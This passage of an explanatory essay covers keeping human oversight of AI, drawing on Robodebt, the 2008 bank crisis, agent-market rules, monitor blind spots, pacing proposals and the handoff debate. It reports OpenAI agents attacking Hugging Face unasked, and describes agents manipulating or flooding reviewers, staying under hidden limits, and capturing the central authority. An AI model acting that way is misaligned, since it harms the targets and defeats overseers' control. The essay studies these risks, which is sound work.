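Robodebt is the least gradual of the four cases, because the government removed most human checking within about two years. The response, however, was slow. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way didn't fit the law. Public servants, community groups and people who received the notices then complained for years. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that debts based only on averages were invalid. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the scheme continued.

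This shows how a safeguard can work in each case it handles and still fail to correct the system. Someone who appealed could have their debt cancelled, but the same calculation kept producing debts for people who didn't appeal. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging. According to the Greens' account, the scheme claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people. The account also cites the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million, although it was supposed to save money.

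The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The Commission's recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* describes this body as examining how the systems work technically and whether they treat people fairly. Such an auditor could have noticed that thousands of separate complaints had the same cause.

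The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. But on automation it promised only to consider a new law and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In April 2026, an opinion article in The New Daily complained that neither existed yet. It also described newer programmes in which a reviewer who disagrees with an automated decision can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. Carney, now writing as a legal scholar in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. The government has not put the two main recommendations on automation into practice, so there is no evidence yet on whether they would work.

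### Banks that looked safe one at a time

The build-up to the 2008 financial crisis also consisted of steps that made sense to the people taking them. Lenders gave mortgages to riskier borrowers and sold the loans on, often packaged into complicated securities. Investment banks bought such securities with money they had to repay within days. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that American mortgage debt had almost doubled between 2001 and 2007. By one measure, some investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for every $1 of their own capital, so a 2.5% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped them out.

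Supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital for its own risks. In July 2007 the British bank Northern Rock announced a higher dividend because, under new rules, it seemed to have capital to spare. By September its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings, because the bank could no longer borrow from the markets that had supplied much of its funding. A bank can also weaken the system by selling risky securities to protect itself, because the sale lowers their price and leaves every other bank that holds them with less capital.

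Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had warned for years before the 2008 financial crisis that credit could build up dangerously while individual banks looked healthy. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had failed to use powers they already had, such as the Federal Reserve's power to set stricter mortgage standards. Better information about the whole financial system might therefore have achieved little without someone willing to act on it.

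One of the main remedies is the countercyclical capital buffer, which the international Basel III rules introduced in 2010. Banks have to build up extra capital while credit is growing quickly, and regulators release it when conditions worsen, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The standard guide starts from the credit gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and the long-term trend of that ratio. For gaps between 2 and 10 percentage points:

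buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The buffer is zero below that range and normally 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets above it. If debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. But the trend is a moving baseline. If debt stays at 150% for years, the trend may rise to 148%, and the formula then gives a buffer of zero even though debt is no lower. Partly for this reason, regulators treat the formula as a guide and can set a different figure.

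Spain provides some of the best evidence on such buffers because it introduced a similar system in 2000. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) compared banks that were affected to different degrees by changes to the rules. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer increased a bank's lending to firms by about 9 percentage points, and the firms were more likely to survive. The buffers did less to restrain the boom, since firms that couldn't borrow from one bank often went to another. They were also far too small for the crisis, and in 2012 Spain needed European help to rescue its banks.

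The COVID-19 pandemic was another test. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and estimated that this could support up to £190 billion of lending. The cut's effect on actual lending is hard to isolate because governments were guaranteeing many loans at the same time. Many other countries had no buffer to release because they had never raised it above zero. Several regulators have since decided to keep a buffer in normal times, so they no longer have to recognise a boom before they act.

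### Remedies that recur

| Remedy | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline | The shuttle's original design, which allowed no damage to the seals; a standing capital buffer | Accepting damage as normal contributed to two accidents; standing buffers are too recent for a full test |
| Independent authority to stop | NASA's technical authority; courts and a proposed auditor for automated decisions | A court ruling ended Robodebt; NASA did not keep its authority fully independent |
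| Practised skills | Manual flying and simulator training | Mental skills fade without practice, but the effect of the new training on accidents is unknown |
| Supervision of the whole system | Capital buffers; an auditor who looks for patterns across decisions | Buffers supported lending in Spain but did not prevent a banking crisis |

Independence seems to be the hardest of these to maintain. NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they checked, and the manager who imposed the launch constraint could also waive it. The same weakness could affect a company that appoints someone to stop its AI agents but judges that person by how quickly the agents finish their work.

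The remedies also depend on one another. A fixed baseline would have shown that the shuttle's seals were getting worse, but only someone with the authority to stop the flights could have acted on it. A pilot who practises regularly has both the skill to notice a problem and the authority to take over.

### Limits of the comparison

Investigators chose these cases because they ended badly. After a shuttle explodes, they can easily pick out the memos warning of the failure from the many about other parts. NASA did stop flights for problems it considered clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. Vaughan also notes that people looking back can't see the accidents that the reforms after Challenger may have prevented. To learn how often accepting small problems leads to disaster, researchers would need to study organisations that accepted similar problems and came to no harm.

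The inquiries also had a clear event to explain, or at least a court ruling. Without either, a company's slow loss of oversight might not lead to an inquiry.

In all four cases, people could still take over. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. Pilots can switch off an autopilot, the Australian government could cancel the debts, and central banks could lend to banks in trouble. These options were sometimes slow and expensive, and they relied on engineers, pilots and officials who still knew how to do the work. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how an organisation would recover if it no longer had such people.

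## Structural measures: limits, independent checks, pacing and resilience

Organisations are more likely to keep people who can take over from AI if something stops them from delegating too much to it. Testing reviewers and tracking indicators can reveal a decline in oversight, but neither removes the pressures behind it. Structural measures would act on those pressures by changing what people may delegate, how AI agents deal with one another, how fast companies develop AI, or how well society copes when AI fails.

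The evidence for these measures comes mostly from arguments and mathematical models rather than trials. Kulveit and colleagues propose several of the measures, but write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Limits on delegation

The simplest measures forbid or discourage some kinds of delegation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three legal limits, each with a cost and a fairly obvious way around it:

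| Limit | How it would help | Cost | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions: a person must make certain critical choices | Keeps human judgement where mistakes matter most | Slower decisions, and worse ones where AI judges better | A person signs whatever the AI recommends |
| Restrictions on AI owning assets or trading in markets | Keeps resources in human hands | Some useful transactions don't happen | A human owner lets AI run the company |
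| Progressive taxes on AI revenue | Pays for people's incomes and subsidises human work in key sectors | Useful AI services become dearer | A company attributes the revenue to its human staff |

Reserving a decision for a person protects oversight only if that person has time to make it. An official who must decide 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Green's research on government algorithms suggests that many such officials would follow the algorithm's recommendation.

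Taxes can keep people in work that AI does more cheaply. If a human reviewer costs a hospital $40,000 a year more than an AI system, a tax that raises $200 million a year could cover the difference for 5,000 reviewers. If AI becomes cheaper and the difference grows to $50,000, the same revenue would cover only 4,000. The tax might raise more as AI spreads, but the government would then depend more on AI companies' profits for revenue and less on its citizens' work.

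Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps because each one gives up some of the value that AI could create. The more value a limit gives up, the more people gain by evading it. Paying lawyers $100,000 to find a loophole isn't worthwhile for a company if the rule costs it $10,000 a year, but it becomes worthwhile once better AI raises that cost to $1 million. A limit can therefore fail even if nobody weakens it. Countries without such limits may also grow richer and more powerful than countries with them.

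A stopgap can still be useful. Lost skills are among the hardest things to recover, so a rule requiring hospitals to keep training radiologists for another ten years would preserve options that a later government might need.

### Faster democracy and understandable outputs

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest strengthening people's own influence, for instance by making democratic processes faster, more representative and more robust. A government that could act faster could wait for better evidence. In the earlier example of a tipping point at 50%, a government whose laws took three years to work had to act when AI's published share of major decisions reached 30%. If its laws took one year, it could wait until 40%.

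Faster democratic decision-making leaves less time for debate. Kulveit and colleagues doubt, for example, that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. If AI-made media misled voters, a faster system would turn their mistaken beliefs into law sooner.

They also suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science by themselves. A government might, for instance, reject an AI-drafted tax law unless trained accountants could apply it without AI. This would sometimes mean rejecting a better law because nobody could understand it. The main difficulty is that an explanation can convince people without helping them find errors, as some of the trials with doctors suggest. The requirement would work better if it were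 based on whether people could find planted errors in the output, rather than on whether they felt they understood it.

### AI delegates

Another of their proposals is an AI delegate that argues for one person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. Such a delegate might read a 2,000-page transport plan overnight, find that the plan would close its user's bus route, and object before the deadline. Few people could do this themselves, so here the delegate would give its user influence they didn't have before.

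However, users would have to check that their delegates represented them faithfully. Someone whose delegate makes 500 small decisions a day is in much the same position as the payment team reading its monitor's summaries. Users could pick ten past decisions at random each month, make them again without seeing the delegate's choices, and compare the results. This would reveal a delegate that ignored their wishes, but not one that had gradually changed those wishes to match its own choices.

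Delegates built on the same model could also make the same mistake for everyone. Suppose delegates vote on behalf of 10 million people in a close two-candidate election and get 2% of the votes wrong. If the 200,000 mistakes are independent and equally likely to favour either candidate, they typically change the margin by about 900 votes. If they all favour the same candidate, they change it by 400,000.

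Even a perfectly faithful delegate couldn't restore all of people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and employers listen to people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Even a skilled negotiator can't make the other side need the person it represents. Delegates would therefore help most while people still had something to bargain with.

### Rules for populations of agents

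Delegates would mostly deal with other AI agents, many of them working for companies and governments. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for such populations of agents. The Google DeepMind researchers are concerned that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) might first appear as a network of more limited agents. One agent could find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a report none could produce alone.

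Tests of each agent separately would miss this. The network's abilities might also grow continuously, with no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend following trends as well as setting thresholds. Their design has four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Give agents good incentives and stop trouble from spreading | Reputation, deposits, charges for harm to others, circuit breakers |
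| Basic agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that the rules didn't prevent | Risk indicators, human overseers, red-team tests |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Agents would trade in a controlled area, with guarded connections to the outside world. Each would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its actions. An agent that broke the rules would lose its reputation and, as a result, its access to the market. It might also lose a deposit. If an agent could gain $10,000 by cheating and had a 20% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable, assuming the agent kept the gain even if caught.

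Other rules would charge agents for harm to the rest of the market. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee than one that added new information, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that careful agents will lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. They suggest safety certificates that would let these agents charge more, but concede that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

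Circuit breakers would slow or stop agents when an indicator crossed a limit, for instance after a sudden jump in transactions. The response could range from higher fees for a few agents to a pause in all non-essential activity. Circuit breakers suit a flash crash better than a slow change. If transactions between agents grew by 5% a month, they would more than triple in two years without any sudden jump. Agents may also learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend limits that are hidden and change over time. But outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has loosened a hidden limit.

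The design still relies on people to approve important actions before they affect the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues admit this may not be enough, because a capable group of agents could manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they could check. The researchers want several independent bodies of trained overseers with the power to intervene, supported by automated tools. These overseers could lose skill and attention like any others, so someone would have to keep testing them.

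Support for the design comes mainly from comparisons with financial markets, and many of its parts are still undeveloped. Its main drawback is that it makes agents less useful, because they create economic value by affecting the outside world and every guarded connection slows them down. The most serious objection is that the market would need some central authority to enforce its rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture that authority and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

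### Prevention of irreversible harm

Several layers protect much better than one only if they mostly fail for different reasons. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse what happens when they don't. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. They start from the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, and adapt it to AI agents:

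expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can offset irreversible harm by an AI agent the way capital offsets a bank's losses. Money can replace what a bank loses on a bad loan, but it can't make leaked medical records secret again.

They therefore favour prevention over detection for this kind of harm. Prevention here means taking away an agent's ability to perform the dangerous action, or cutting the connections that would let one fault reach everyone. In a simplified version of their model, the probability of at least one irreversible catastrophe within T years is:

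P = 1 − e^(−λT)

Here λ (lambda) is the average number of such catastrophes a year. If λ is 0.005, the probability over ten years is 4.9%. Detecting a catastrophe after it has happened doesn't change λ, so the probability stays at 4.9%. If a company halved λ by removing some of its agents' permissions, the probability would fall to 2.5%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action before it happens. A check that holds a payment until review is complete doesn't fit that assumption. The model is therefore a strong argument against relying on alerts that arrive too late, but not against every monitor.

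Prevention also lasts longer than detection. Nagaraj and Lee point out that removing a dangerous ability protects against attackers however capable they become, while defenders have to keep improving their detectors. Prevention also helps against the gradual erosion of oversight, because an agent without access to the payment system can't misuse it even if its reviewers have stopped paying attention. But someone could restore the access later, so the company would need to treat restoring it as a major decision.

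Restrictions make the agent less useful, and companies may not voluntarily restrict it enough. Suppose a restriction costs a bank $3 million and prevents expected losses of $2 million for the bank and $5 million for others. The bank has no financial reason to adopt it, even though society would gain a net $4 million. Nagaraj and Lee find the same kind of underinvestment in their model of cyberattacks and use it to argue for regulation.

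### Agents and monitors with shared blind spots

When many agents use the same underlying model, one fault can affect all of them at once. In an invented example, each agent has a 1% chance of failing this year. On average 1% of them fail, whether they use separate models or a shared one, but the bad years look completely different:

| Number of agents | Average share that fails in the worst 1% of years, if they fail independently | The same, if one shared fault causes every failure |
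|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 100% |

Adding agents spreads the risk only if they fail independently. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the risk from a shared model cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are.

They find a similar floor for monitors, which matters because AI companies often build monitors from their own models. Suppose three checks each miss 30% of errors:

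| How the checks fail | Errors that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% |
| All three miss the same 10% of errors, and fail independently on the rest | 11% |
| Always together | 30% |

In the middle case, each check misses 30% of all errors, made up of the whole shared blind spot and about 22% of the errors outside it. Together, the three checks miss the whole blind spot and about 1% of the other errors. Adding seven more checks with the same blind spot would only reduce the share of all errors missed to about 10%.

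A company that tested each check separately would find a 30% miss rate in every case. To find a shared blind spot, it has to test all the checks on the same planted errors and count how many they all miss.

Adding a weaker check can help more than duplicating a stronger one if the weaker check fails independently. Two copies of a monitor that misses 30% of errors may still miss 30% together. Pairing that monitor with an independent one that misses 40% reduces the share of missed errors to 12%. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting dependence on any single underlying model before problems occur. This could mean paying for several suppliers, including some with less capable models.

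They warn that agents using different models can still fail together if they rely more on one another's judgement in a crisis. A compromised agent could also persuade others in ordinary language, so cutting the technical links between them might not contain the problem. All the numbers in their model are illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated them for real groups of agents.

Human reviewers should make different mistakes from AI monitors, but they must also be good at the task. Anthropic's paid testers caught very few of the commands that its automated check had missed.

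### Amodei's call to slow down

All these checks would be easier to build and test if AI changed more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

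His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, who can verify that they keep their commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

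Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He isn't asking companies to stop training models, but he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

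In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law, including a "waiting period". For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time this would gain:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
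|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, which Anthropic has agreed to try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume the waiting period continues throughout the transition. They suggest the proposed rule would gain months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland supports the rule but wants a longer waiting period.

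### Enforcement and rivals

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies the basic obstacle to a slowdown in its title. Suppose two companies each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does, although both would gain more if they both slowed down than if they both raced.

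A penalty can change this. If a company is fined 2 points for racing, slowing down becomes the better choice in every case. But if evaluators catch only half of the violations, the average fine falls to 1 point and the advantage of slowing down disappears. An agreement therefore needs evaluators who can detect violations and someone who can punish them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race but doesn't think the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to go public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Amodei's later proposals partly meet this objection, since they would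 require evaluators by law and let the government block dangerous models.

Agreements between competitors can also harm customers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. A government could reduce this danger by setting the limits itself, so that competitors would not have to negotiate with one another.

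The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argues the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland, by contrast, thinks making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead will last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

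Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. In *Chapter 8* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes doing this through the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, which are scarce and much easier to track than software. Chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless an authority kept renewing their licence. Aguirre wants to use such controls to prohibit runaway development towards superintelligence, a much stronger measure than pacing. The controls would also give enormous power to whoever issued the licences, much as a market of agents would to its central authority.

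Pacing would help oversight by giving reviewers time to learn about each new model. But people can lose oversight without any new models, as the payment team did by delegating more and more to its agents. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies could still spend years handing over work to the systems they already have. A waiting period would help more if companies had to test their reviewers during it and could deploy the new model only if the reviewers passed.

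### Resilience

Slowing development can also give the rest of society time to prepare. Axios quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that companies may have to pace AI so that society can "harden" around new capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and urge institutional reform.

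They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to transform society and people who defend things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do.

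If they are right, institutions have more time to act than the speed of AI research suggests. Most of the executives saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity, which fits this view, but the rapid growth of AI-led research at Anthropic does not fit it. Organisations that build AI may change much faster than those that only use it.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This suggests that human judgement will remain valuable for longer in open-ended work. But reviewers find mistakes hardest to recognise in open-ended work, so organisations may hand it to AI before AI does it well.

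For human oversight, resilience could mean that a hospital practises working without its AI systems, keeps a second supplier, and knows how long it can manage if both fail. This has a visible cost and an uncertain benefit. If 100 employees spend 5% of their time practising without AI, the hospital pays five full-time salaries' worth for work it could do more cheaply with AI. A competitor that skipped the practice would look more efficient until something went wrong, so the law may need to require resilience too.

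Resilience doesn't require anyone to predict which system will fail, but it works less well against a permanent loss of influence, in which the AI systems keep running and people have less and less say. A society can recover from a failure only if it still has people who can take over and the authority to let them.

### The dispute over handoff

All these proposals assume that people should stay in charge, an assumption that people in the AI industry were openly arguing about by late 2026. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines "handoverism", a term used by critics, as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Doing so would hand over far more control than letting agents run a company's research.

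Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October lecture that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governing bodies. He rejected this view and said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is a version of the lecture, published as a personal view. OpenAI then took a similar position officially in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people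 AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase.

People who accept handoff mostly describe it as the least bad option. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who said it was "not my preferred outcome". He thought nobody could now prevent superintelligence and saw no alternative to handoff once it existed, and he preferred rule by a benevolent AI to everyone dying. Davidson had earlier argued, more positively, that people might gain effective control by delegating to aligned AI.

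It is unclear how many people in the industry hold such views. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handoff, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing it, so the figure is at best a rough impression.

People also disagree about who belongs on which side. In late November, Axios reported that executives at other companies were criticising the view, which they considered common inside Anthropic, that people should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports handing over control. Williams doesn't believe him, citing his writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said publicly. Amodei has written that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised"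 for a company to let AI models build their successors without human intervention and understanding.

Mowshowitz's main criticism applies to both camps. He argues that most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want handoff, but they have no stable alternative. The only stable alternative he considers no worse than handoff is not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, another participant in the debate, hopes that people can stay in control by using aligned AI to monitor and contain misaligned AI. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path, and Mowshowitz notes that it would require capping the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do.

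The claim that handoff is inevitable is a prediction about what people will do, and people who believe it may be less likely to resist. But opposing handoff in principle doesn't prevent it. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says that commitment to AI has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success, and that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goals. A company could therefore sincerely reject handoff and still reach it through its own decisions about permissions, reviews and hiring.
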